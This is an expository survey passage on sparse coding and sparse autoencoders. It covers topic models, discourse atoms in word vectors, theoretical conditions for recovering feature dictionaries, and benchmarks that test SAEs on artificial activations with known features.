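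The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave each word about 4% more probability than LDA did. But people found its intruders the hardest to identify, and LDA did best on this test in most cases. Part of the gap may come from the test itself because, as Chang and colleagues note, the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one shown, which makes it harder to spot even if both topics are sound. The result still shows that a better fit doesn't guarantee more meaningful topics, though it doesn't show which model is closer to the truth.

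### Discourse atoms

Sparse coding reached language through word vectors, the lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign to words on the basis of the words around them. Each word gets one vector, even if it has several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

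v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie, clothing) + α₂v(tie, drawn match) + …

They derived this from a model in which a slowly changing "discourse" vector represents what a text is about, and words are more probable when their vectors point in a similar direction to it. In this model, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

They tested the prediction by creating words with known senses. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. With 1,000 such pairs, the GloVe vector of the invented word had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sum of the two original vectors. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was 0.77. The sum is a good approximation, but the test did not try to recover the original vectors, which were already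 known.

To find the parts for real words, Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia. They used about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowed at most five per word. They chose the number of atoms by repeating the procedure from different random starting points. At about 2,000, a large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another. They removed around 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

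For "tie", the five atoms lie near words for clothing ("trousers", "blouse"), league seasons ("season", "teams"), match results ("scoreline", "goalless"), electrical wiring ("wires", "cables") and opera singing ("operatic", "soprano"). The first four are plausible senses of the word, although two concern sport. Arora and colleagues say the last atom or two are often mistakes. For "spring", one atom covers car suspensions and another creeks, while the season seems to be split among several.

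For a larger test, students described 704 dictionary senses of 200 ambiguous words, using eight related words for each sense. The algorithm received an ambiguous word and 20 of these descriptions, including all the word's true senses, and chose four. On average, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would have been correct about 18% of the time. The algorithm did about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English.

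The result is good evidence that word vectors contain separable information about senses, but weaker evidence that each atom is a sense. English has far more senses than the 2,000 atoms, so Arora and colleagues considered the atoms too coarse to represent individual senses. Their algorithm also used the vector of the whole word. An atom is closer to a topic that many words share, such as clothing, which is why they compared their results with topic models.

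### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) argues for the claim in its title. It applies SAEs to embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes for whole documents or images, and adapts LDA to these vectors with a continuous topic model. A document still has topic proportions θ, but each topic is now a direction. The model draws many small contributions instead of words. For each contribution, it draws a topic according to θ, a direction close to that topic's main direction, and a random strength. The embedding D is the sum of these contributions plus noise.

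To get from this model to an SAE, they make three assumptions:

- The contributions become ever more numerous and ever weaker, while their expected total stays finite.
- Every contribution to a topic points in exactly the same direction.
- Given θ, the total strengths of different topics are independent of one another.

The total strength s of all topics then follows a gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers, with shape κ and rate β. If κ is large, the topics' shares of that total are close to θ. The embedding is then approximately Wa plus noise, where the columns of W are the topic directions and a = sθ lists the strength of each topic. This is the SAE decoder without its offset. The most probable s and θ for a given embedding are those that minimize

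‖D − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ(1 − αₖ) log θₖ

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the αₖ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. Setting κ and every αₖ to 1 removes both logarithms. Because the shares add up to 1, s is the sum of the strengths, which is their L1 norm. This leaves the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is the loss of an L1 SAE. The penalty's weight λ corresponds to 2σ²β, so noisier embeddings need a stronger penalty. For SAEs that fix the number of active latents, such as TopK, Girrbach and Akata give a similar argument that replaces the penalty with a hard limit.

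The derivation has a gap because one step needs a large κ, but a later step sets κ to 1. At κ = 1, the shares can be far from θ. For example, if a document's true proportions are 50/50, one of the two topics would supply more than 90% of the total strength in about four out of ten cases.

Setting every αₖ to 1 also makes all mixtures equally likely, which is an odd assumption for documents with few topics. With 3,072 topics, the number of latents in Girrbach and Akata's main experiments, even the largest topic would typically make up only about 0.3% of a document. The zeros in the solution come from choosing the single most probable explanation, not from an assumption that most topics are absent. The same loss follows from the simpler assumptions behind Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, so deriving it from a topic model does not show that embeddings arise from topics.

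Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, not directions for steering. Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations. They think this conclusion explains why steering with SAEs has had disappointing results, but their topic model doesn't predict those results. In the topic model, adding a topic's direction to an embedding gives the embedding of a document with more of that topic. Whether a network responds accordingly depends on its later layers, which the topic model leaves out.

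To test how well SAEs find themes, they trained L1 SAEs on embeddings of news, reviews and tweets, learned a list of word probabilities for each latent, and merged similar latents into 50 to 500 topics. They then compared these topics with those of eight other topic models on five text collections, using a language model as the judge. With 50 topics, the judge found the intruder (the one word in six that didn't belong to the topic) 54% of the time for the SAE, compared with 45% for the best competitor and 17% for guessing. With 500 topics, it did so 40% of the time for the SAE and 32% for the best competitor. The SAE's topics were also the second most varied. On three image collections, the SAE barely led in finding intruders at 50 topics, with 42.6% compared with 42.3%.

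A coherent topic can still be wrong for a particular document, so Girrbach and Akata also had the judge rate whether the topics active for a document were relevant to it. The judge rated 38% of the SAE's topics as relevant, compared with 29% for the best competitor. It may have wrongly rejected some topics, because broad topics are hard to match to a text. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that the strength of a latent does not always reflect the importance of its topic, and that embeddings also contain information about sentiment, style and length, which an SAE may pick up along with the themes.

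The derivation also takes the dictionary W as given, so it explains how to find the strengths for known directions but not why training should find the true directions. The four-word example shows that training may not find them. Suppose an SAE has no offset and decoder columns of length 1, and receives the word probabilities of those documents as its activations. Both pairs of topics allow perfect reconstruction, but whatever the document's mixture, the L1 penalty is proportional to 0.71 for A and B and 0.58 for A' and B', so training would favour the false pair.

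## When mathematics guarantees recovery

The four-word documents were exact mixtures of two topics, yet the L1 penalty was lower for the wrong pair. So recovery isn't guaranteed even when the data really are sums of fixed directions. Mathematicians have worked out what else has to hold, mostly for the ideal case of activations without noise. Even without noise, there may be two sparse ways to write the same activation as a combination of the true directions. Two different dictionaries may also fit the whole dataset equally well. And when only one dictionary fits the data, training may not find it.

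### One code for each activation

Suppose we know the dictionary of n directions in d dimensions and want to find an activation's code, which lists the strength of each direction. At most k features are on. If two different codes produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. So every code is unique if any 2k directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this uniqueness requirement the spark condition.

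Nobody can check every set of 2k directions in a large dictionary, but the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions, offers a shortcut. Suppose that 2k directions of length 1 did sum to zero with coefficients c₁ to c₂ₖ, of which c₁ is the largest in size. Taking the dot product with f₁ gives

c₁ = −(c₂ f₁·f₂ + … + c₂ₖ f₁·f₂ₖ)

Each of the 2k − 1 terms on the right is at most μ|c₁| in size, so the equation is impossible if (2k − 1)μ < 1. In other words, codes are unique if

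k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

For the three colours in a plane, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, which allows one active feature. A coherence of 0.15 allows three. SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, has about 34 features active at a time, which the bound would allow only if μ were below 0.015. Large dictionaries can't have coherence that low in spaces of ordinary size. The Welch bound implies that any 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, so the coherence bound allows at most 14 active features there.

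This is a worst-case bound, so codes can be unique even with more active features than it allows. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.9 and all the others are perpendicular to them and to each other. The bound guarantees uniqueness for only one active feature, but all the directions are independent, so every code is unique. The bound also doesn't account for the signs of the strengths. Two active colours have a single explanation only because SAEs don't allow negative strengths. If they did, blue at −1 would land on the same point as red and green each at 1.

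Typical dictionaries do much better than the worst case. If the directions are random, any d of them are independent with probability 1, so codes with up to d/2 active features are unique. In 768 dimensions that is 384 features. But finding the code by trying every combination would take far too long, and a little noise could change the answer. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a stricter condition under which practical search methods succeed. As Hillar and Sommer explain, it holds for many kinds of random dictionary when

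d ≥ C k log(n/k)

where C is a constant. For 34 active features out of 16,896, k log(n/k) is about 211, so 768 dimensions are enough if C is below about 3.6. The features of a trained network need not be spread out like random directions, however, and related features may well lie close together.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that a network trained for classification represents the hidden causes of its data up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then recover these causes, apart from their order. Their argument, which builds on compressed sensing, assumes that the network keeps all the information about the causes. This assumption fails for the mains voltage in the lamp example. Compressed sensing by itself also assumes that the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it.

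### One dictionary for the whole dataset

The order and scale of the directions are always arbitrary. Whether the data determine everything else depends on how the features combine.

Five directions in four dimensions can be arranged so that every pair has a cosine of −0.25. The coherence bound is then 2.5, which allows two active features. If exactly two are active for each input, the activations lie on ten planes through the origin, one for each pair of features. Two planes that share a feature meet along that feature's direction, and all other pairs of planes meet only at the origin. Anyone who finds the planes can therefore identify the five directions as the lines where planes meet.

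Any two points lie on some plane through the origin, so finding each real plane requires at least a third point on it as evidence. Three random points for each of the ten pairs, 30 in all, are enough. Hillar and Sommer proved more generally that if the spark condition holds and the data contain k + 1 random points for every combination of k features, then with probability 1 only one dictionary of the true size can reproduce the data with at most k active features per input.

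Under these conditions, perfect reconstruction implies recovery, whichever algorithm achieves it. The earlier examples of perfect reconstruction with wrong directions each broke at least one of these conditions. The SAE with latents pointing right, left, up and down had four latents for three features. The rotated arrows were an alternative to the true ones when two colours were on, but the spark condition failed because four directions in a plane are never independent. In the four-word documents, both topics were always present, so the codes weren't sparse.

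A correct dictionary may also look meaningless. In an example from Hillar and Sommer, a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 pixel image patches to half as many numbers. The dictionary that sparse coding learned from the compressed patches looks like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the familiar Gabor-like edges. This is evidence that sparse coding finds the same structure before and after compression, but not that edges are the causes of photographs.

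The amount of data the theorem requires grows very quickly with the number of features active at a time. With 16,896 features and three active at a time, it takes about 3.2 trillion points. With 34 active, there are about 10¹⁰⁵ combinations, nearly all of which would never occur in any dataset. Hillar and Sommer mention experiments that succeeded with less data than their theorems require, so this much data is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also requires the correct number of features. An SAE with one extra latent could use it for red and green together, and would then need one active latent instead of two whenever both are on in the right proportion.

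*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) guarantees recovery from far less data, but only for dictionaries without superposition. The dictionary has as many directions as dimensions, and the directions are linearly independent. Each feature is on with the same small probability, independently of the others, and its strength is random and equally likely to be positive or negative.

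They consider each feature's strengths across all the inputs. Because the dictionary is square and invertible, any other exact dictionary of that size gives strengths that are weighted sums of the true ones. If two features are each on for 1% of inputs, a mixture of them is on for nearly 2%. The sparsest lists of strengths therefore belong to the true features. This reasoning would fail for two features that are always on together, since a mixture of them is on no more often than either alone.

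With n features, a constant multiple of n log n inputs is enough to determine the dictionary uniquely. For 768 features, n log n is about 5,100. When only a few features are active per input, no method could succeed with far fewer inputs, because every feature has to appear at least once. Spielman and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds the dictionary by solving a series of L1 problems, and proved that it works with around n² log² n inputs that each have up to roughly √n active features (about 28 for n = 768). With somewhat more active features per input, algorithms of this style fail with high probability, even though the data still determine the dictionary.

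### What an SAE's encoder can compute

SAEs add a difficulty of their own, because one fixed formula has to turn every activation into a code. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work through an example with three directions 120 degrees apart, which is the geometry of the three colours. Let red be on at 0.7, green at 0.5 and blue at 0.3. If the encoder measures along the true directions, it gets:

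- red: 0.7 − (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3
- green: 0.5 − (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0
- blue: 0.3 − (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = −0.3

After the ReLU, the code is (0.3, 0, 0). Two of the three features are missing, and the remaining one has less than half its true strength.

No method could have avoided all of this loss, because a point doesn't determine the strengths when all three colours can be on. Here (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces exactly the same point as (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The first code is sparser, but the SAE doesn't recover it either, because it gives too little red and no green.

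Better encoder weights can't fix this. To measure red correctly when green may also be on, a latent must respond with 1 to the red arrow and 0 to the green one. Because the three arrows sum to zero, its response to the blue arrow must then be −1. But to measure red correctly when blue may be on, its response to blue must be 0, so no single set of weights works in both cases. A search can handle both because it may use one formula for points between red and green and another for points between red and blue.

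The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same activation. "Amortisation" here means learning the encoder's formula once, during training. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap can't be zero for all sparse codes if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be on at once, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the correct code can be found. They reason that, before the nonlinearity, an encoder's outputs lie in a space with no more dimensions than the activation, which is too few to produce every sparse code correctly. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap depends on training as well as on the encoder's form.

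To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely its codes correlated with the true ones. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When they supplied only the true dictionary, searching for the best code for each input did better than either encoder. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding produced codes more than 10% better than the SAE's and a dictionary about 10% better. A weak encoder can therefore damage the dictionary too, because training fits the dictionary to the encoder's codes.

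These experiments used only 1,024 training examples, and the strengths were as often negative as positive, whereas an SAE assumes they are never negative. O'Neill and colleagues report an even larger gap with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. They also tested the methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, for which the true codes are unknown. A language model could explain the latents from the encoder with a hidden layer better than those from the SAE, with median scores of 0.83 and about 0.6. Sparse coding did no better than the SAE on these activations, which they attribute to poor tuning.

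The gap matters less if we only want to know which features are active. Suppose all active features have strength 1. An inactive feature then has a measured strength of at most kμ, and an active one has at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. A threshold can separate them whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the coherence bound again. With μ = 0.15 and three active features, these limits are 0.45 and 0.7, so a threshold of 0.6 classifies every feature correctly even though the measured strengths of active features can be wrong by up to 0.3.

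Beyond the bound, detection gets worse gradually. When feature directions are random, the interference from different features partly cancels. For example, if 34 of 16,896 features in 768 dimensions are active with strength 1, the interference on each measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A threshold of 0.75 would then miss about four of the 34 active features and falsely detect about three others.

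An L1 penalty distorts the strengths even when only one feature exists and nothing interferes. Suppose the true strength is 2 and the penalty has weight 1. The SAE then chooses the strength x that minimizes

(2 − x)² + x

The slope is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 at the correct strength. A small reduction from the correct strength barely changes the squared error but lowers the penalty in proportion to the reduction, so the best choice is always too low. In general, a penalty with weight λ reduces every strength above λ/2 by λ/2 and sets every smaller one to zero. In this example λ = 1, so a feature with strength 0.4 would be set to zero.

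Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, count this shrinkage among the main weaknesses of L1 SAEs. It affects the features' strengths first and need not change their directions. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage but still have the amortisation gap, because the values they pass on are linear measurements.

### Whether training finds the true directions

An SAE could learn a perfect dictionary even if its encoder is imperfect. Cui and colleagues studied when this happens in a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for encoder and decoder, has no biases, and minimizes reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. They proved that the true directions minimize this error in the limit of extreme sparsity, provided no two directions have a positive cosine and there are at least as many latents as features. In that limit, the SAE also recovers the features'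 strengths correctly.

This is because inputs with two active features become negligibly rare compared with inputs that have one, and the encoder is exact for inputs with one, as it was for single colours. For a fixed number of features, though, the limit means that most inputs have no active feature, whereas language models are usually assumed to have dozens of features active at once. In experiments with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer features as the data became sparser, which fits the theorem.

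They make further claims, to which the three colours are counterexamples. One is that the true directions minimize the error at any sparsity if the features form a regular polygon, such as the triangle of colours. But when red, green and blue are on at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the true directions leave a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. The four latents pointing right, left, up and down explain all of it, and they satisfy all the model's restrictions, including the one on width.

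The other claim, that under extreme sparsity the solution is unique if there are exactly as many latents as features, requires a restriction on the SAE that matches the sparsity of the data. Without one, a wrong dictionary can do as well as the true one. If the rotated arrows are lengthened to √2, a red point at strength 1 turns on two latents at 0.71 each, and their sum is exactly the red point. The same is true for green and blue, so this dictionary has zero error on single colours. A limit of one active latent would rule it out.

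Chen and colleagues did prove that a form of SAE training reaches the true directions with several features on at once. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias. Ordinary training updates the weights, while a separate rule handles the biases:

1. Divide the latents into groups and give each group a target frequency, such as 10% of inputs for one group and 5% for the next.
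2. Count how often each latent fires over a large set of inputs.
3. Lower the bias of a latent that fires more often than its target, and raise the bias of one that almost never fires.

The groups allow some latents to specialize in common features and others in rare ones. The proof covers a simpler version, with one group, a fixed negative bias and a smooth function in place of the ReLU. This version also keeps the SAE's output so small that the latents don't influence one another during training.

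Each latent starts in a random direction. With enough latents, at least one will start noticeably closer to a given feature than to any other. Its negative bias makes this latent fire mainly on inputs that contain the feature. Each update pulls the latent towards a weighted sum of the inputs on which it fired. These inputs share the feature but otherwise differ, so the feature adds up while the rest largely averages out. The latent turns further towards the feature and becomes more selective. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, after a fixed number of steps every feature has at least one latent whose cosine similarity to it approaches 1.

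The theorem has several conditions:

- The feature directions are random, and therefore nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.
- Each input contains only a small, fixed number of features, with strengths that aren't negative.
- All features occur about equally often and are strong enough when they do.
- Any two features rarely occur together. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains a particular other one must be well below 1/√n.
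- The bias is within a certain range, and the SAE is very wide.

The result concerns the features' directions, not their exact strengths, so it doesn't conflict with the amortisation gap. It can also hold even if some latents are not true features. The required width grows roughly as n(1/p)^(1/h²), where p is the target frequency and h measures how strong the features are. With 384 features, three equally strong ones per input and a target frequency of 1%, the formula gives about 384 million latents, nearly all of which could be meaningless. In practice, 1,024 latents were enough for experiments of this size. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between latents, which their proof leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction already contains it, so training pushes other latents towards it less strongly.

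The main test on artificial data used 100,000 activations, each the sum of three random features out of 4,096 in 128 dimensions, and SAEs with 16,384 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent lay within a third of the smallest angle between any two features. Group Bias Adaptation recovered nearly all the features, about as many as TopK, and about three latents fired per input, matching the number of active features. The closest pair among so many random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.45, so the worst-case coherence bound would have guaranteed recovery with only one active feature per input, rather than the three used here.

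The choice of target frequencies helped the method somewhat. They ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%, and each feature was on for about 0.07% of inputs, which falls within that range. According to the theory, a latent learns a feature best if its target is above the feature's own frequency but roughly below the square root of that frequency. This fairly wide margin is useful when nobody knows the frequencies.

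TopK is easier to get wrong because its user must choose K, the number of active latents, and Chen and colleagues describe its results as sensitive to that choice. Setting K too high removes the restriction that singled out the true dictionary, so with K = 2 the rotated arrows would again fit single colours perfectly. If K is too low, the SAE can't represent all the active features separately and may achieve a lower loss by merging those that often occur together.

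Unequal feature frequencies made recovery harder for both versions of bias adaptation. Chen and colleagues made half the features rarer than the rest. With a single group, recovery of the rare features dropped sharply once they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With several groups, the SAE still recovered many rare features that occurred less than a tenth as often.

The limit on features that occur together proved stricter. In an experiment with 256 features, the share of recovered features fell steeply as the rate of co-occurrence approached 1/√n, which was 1/16. A feature that implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", has a co-occurrence rate of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

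## Artificial activations with known features

The proof that SAE training reaches the true directions assumes that features are about equally common and rarely occur together. With artificial activations, researchers can drop such assumptions and still measure how well an SAE recovers the true directions, because they chose those directions themselves. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, of the AI safety company Conjecture, published one such test in a December 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. This test was the starting point for using SAEs on language models.

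### The 2022 experiment

Sharkey and colleagues drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by a strength between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. They trained a simple L1 SAE on these activations, at first with 512 latents.

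The SAE's decoder columns came close to the true directions whenever the weight of the penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. The researchers had thought it plausible that the SAE would reconstruct the data well but learn the wrong directions, and this happened when the penalty was weaker. When it was much stronger, too few latents fired.

The result also held for dictionaries up to eight times too large, although mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) declined slowly. But MMCS counts only the best match for each feature, so in an SAE with 4,096 latents for 512 features, at least 3,584 latents don't affect the score. Many surplus latents in the large dictionaries never fired, so they are easy to discard.

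Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties, at least partly because the loss divided the penalty by the number of latents. Doubling the width therefore halved the penalty on each latent. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly". Other researchers replicated the artificial-data result in 2023.

One reader asked why the directions were random rather than taken from a small trained network, and why all features had the same range of strengths. Sharkey and colleagues replied that random directions in 256 dimensions lie about as far apart as the ones a network would learn, but conceded they had no principled reason for giving every feature the same range.

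### Different symptoms in a language model

Real activations come without a list of true directions, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for signs of recovery that don't require one. They found three in the artificial data:

- Latents that never fire start to appear when the dictionary is too large or the penalty too strong.
- The reconstruction error stays nearly flat over the range of penalties that gives good recovery, then jumps.
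- Two dictionaries of different widths agree best when the smaller one has the right width.

They justified the last sign by arguing that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one. This argument isn't conclusive, because the L1 penalty favoured the wrong pair of topics in the four-word documents, and separate training runs could well agree on that pair.

They then trained SAEs on the activations of the MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons) in a small six-layer language model. The signs did not match. In the layer they treated as typical, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, the loss showed no clear optimum, and dictionaries of different widths often learned quite different features. The possible reasons they listed included dictionaries that were still too small, too little training, background noise, and features that occupy a range of directions rather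 than one.

Because they found no dead latents, they suggested, very tentatively, that a model with 256 dimensions held more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number because many readers made too much of it, and he strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. He was still reasonably happy with the report and expected SAEs to remain a central method. But he thought that SAEs probably don't find the features most relevant to a network's function, and that the features they do find are probably too fine-grained. The artificial data could not have revealed either problem, because no network used it to compute anything.

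### The same kind of SAE on denser data

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested equally simple L1 SAEs on 256 random features in 64 dimensions. In the basic version, each feature was on for one input in 32, so about eight were on at a time. Other versions made some features depend on others. None of 200 training runs recovered the whole dictionary. Even in the best setting, only 3.6% of the features had a latent of their own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The median feature's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73 across settings, compared with the roughly 0.33 that unrelated directions would give.

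The SAEs still reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, because the share of latents they used was 10 to 28 times the share of true features that were active. Doubling the width helped most, while doubling the training time or using a more standard training procedure changed almost nothing.

Plascencia's SAEs may have done something similar to the four latents pointing right, left, up and down, which reconstructed every point in the plane without matching the colours. An SAE with 128 pairs of opposite latents can reconstruct every activation exactly with half its latents on. At the strongest penalty, Plascencia found 45% to 48% of the latents on.

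Such a solution has a lower loss than the true directions. In the basic version, the strongest penalty, with a weight of 0.01, would add about 0.28 per input to the loss for the opposite pairs, but only 0.12 for the correct code. However, a one-step encoder that measures along the true directions can't produce the correct code, because other active features interfere, and its errors would add roughly 1 to the loss. By this estimate, the penalty would have to be at least six times stronger before the true directions gave a lower loss than the opposite pairs.

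The failure is therefore evidence about weak penalties combined with a simple encoder more than about SAEs in general. It is unclear whether a stronger penalty would have helped, since the match with the true directions peaked at a weight of 0.003 and was worse at 0.01.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues objected that earlier tests on artificial data typically had only about two features per dimension. SAEs for language models are often 32 or more times as wide as the activations, which presupposes far more features per dimension. They put 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions. The features were active independently of one another, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data and gave each the correct width and the correct average number of active latents.

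When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, which Korznikov and colleagues say people would normally consider fairly good reconstruction.

In this setting, though, an SAE can get close to 0.67 without learning any directions. Take 3,200 directions at random, unrelated to the true ones. For any input, the 20 that point most nearly towards it have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. Adding them up gives a vector that extends about 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the input. Their sideways parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving about 4.3. With the best overall scaling, this sum explains

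5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.63

of the variance. The true directions, used in the same way, would explain only about 0.7. Reconstruction thus gives training little reason to prefer them.

TopK's success is more surprising. The number of active features varied between inputs in Korznikov and colleagues' data, so BatchTopK's limit, which holds only on average, matched the data better but still led to worse directions. They suggest that TopK's hard limit of 20 latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

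The 99.9% also refers only to directions, and a dictionary with perfect directions could still be badly wrong about which features are active in a given input. When 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, the interference on each measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so some of the 3,180 inactive features will measure higher than many active ones. If an encoder measured along exactly the right directions and kept the 20 largest results, only about seven would belong to active features.

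### Common and rare features

Features in real networks are unlikely to be equally common. Korznikov and colleagues made a second version of the data in which feature frequencies ranged from about three inputs in a million to six in a hundred, again with about 20 features on at a time. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

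Almost all the recovered features were common, although the Matryoshka SAE found somewhat more moderately common features and missed some of the most common. Under this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK recovered exactly the most common features, it missed more than half of all features, but those account for very few of the activations.

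The missing features barely matter for describing a typical activation, but they could be the only ones that matter for finding a rare but dangerous behaviour in a model. Explained variance would not show that they were missing.

### A benchmark with families of features

Korznikov and colleagues kept their features independent, but in SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added the kinds of structure they expect in language models. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 on at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be on only if its parent is on, and no two children of the same parent can be on together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Weaker random correlations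 link features outside the trees too.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they assume a language model always has more features than its SAE has latents. They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million activations each, at several sparsity levels, with five random starts per level.

Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their latents detected the closest true features with an F1 of at most about 0.88, and the latents' directions had an average one-to-one similarity (MCC) of 0.78 to those of the true features. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall but lowered precision, so no level of sparsity gave near-perfect detection.

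Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labels that showed when the feature was on, and the probes did better than the SAEs, with an average F1 of 0.974. The probes had some advantage, since they had labels and the SAEs could learn other features. But the result shows that a single linear measurement with a threshold is enough to detect these features well, so interference alone can't explain the SAEs' lower score.

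The ranking of the architectures is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last, with an MMCS of 0.31 with 20 active latents and 0.38 with 100. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, came first with 0.64 and 0.83. The two teams used different scores and training settings. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted some of theirs to the benchmark. In particular, they added a loss term to their Matryoshka SAEs to revive dead latents, which that architecture is prone to when few latents may fire. Both teams nevertheless found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good recovery.

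### Better reconstruction, worse recovery

Matching-pursuit SAEs showed the clearest conflict between the two goals. They pick the dictionary direction that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on what remains for a fixed number of steps. This procedure takes the place of a separate encoder.

Matching pursuit improves on the simple encoder when the dictionary is correct. When red was on at 2 and green at 1, the simple encoder missed green. Matching pursuit first picks red at its measured strength of 1.5 and subtracts it. The remainder measures 0.75 along green, so the second step picks green.

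On SynthSAEBench, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but their directions and firing matched the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions in the activations from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, which lowered the explained variance for every other kind of SAE but raised it for matching pursuit, even though recovery got worse.

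They conclude that this method exploits accidental overlaps between directions. When many directions are crowded into a small space, a step-by-step search can nearly always find one that fits the remainder, whether or not it belongs to an active feature. A good search also lowers the loss from a wrong dictionary, which weakens the training signal that would correct it. This complicates the case for stronger encoders. O'Neill and colleagues found that searching for the best code beat an SAE's encoder when the dictionary was correct, but here the SAE also has to learn the dictionary.

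Making the features more correlated raised the explained variance of most SAEs but slightly lowered their F1. When the strength of each feature varied more, the learned directions improved but detection got worse, because weak appearances of a feature are hard to tell from interference. The plain L1 SAE learned the best directions in that setting, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why.

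### Crowding, frequency and width

The results range from almost complete recovery to almost none, partly because the tests differ so much:

| Test | Features | Dimensions | On at a time | SAE width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 512 | 256 | a few | 512 and up |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 256 or 512 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 |

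Shi and colleagues warn against treating the recovery percentages as estimates of a single rate, because the data, architectures and matching rules all differ. However, the set-ups suggest which conditions make recovery hard.

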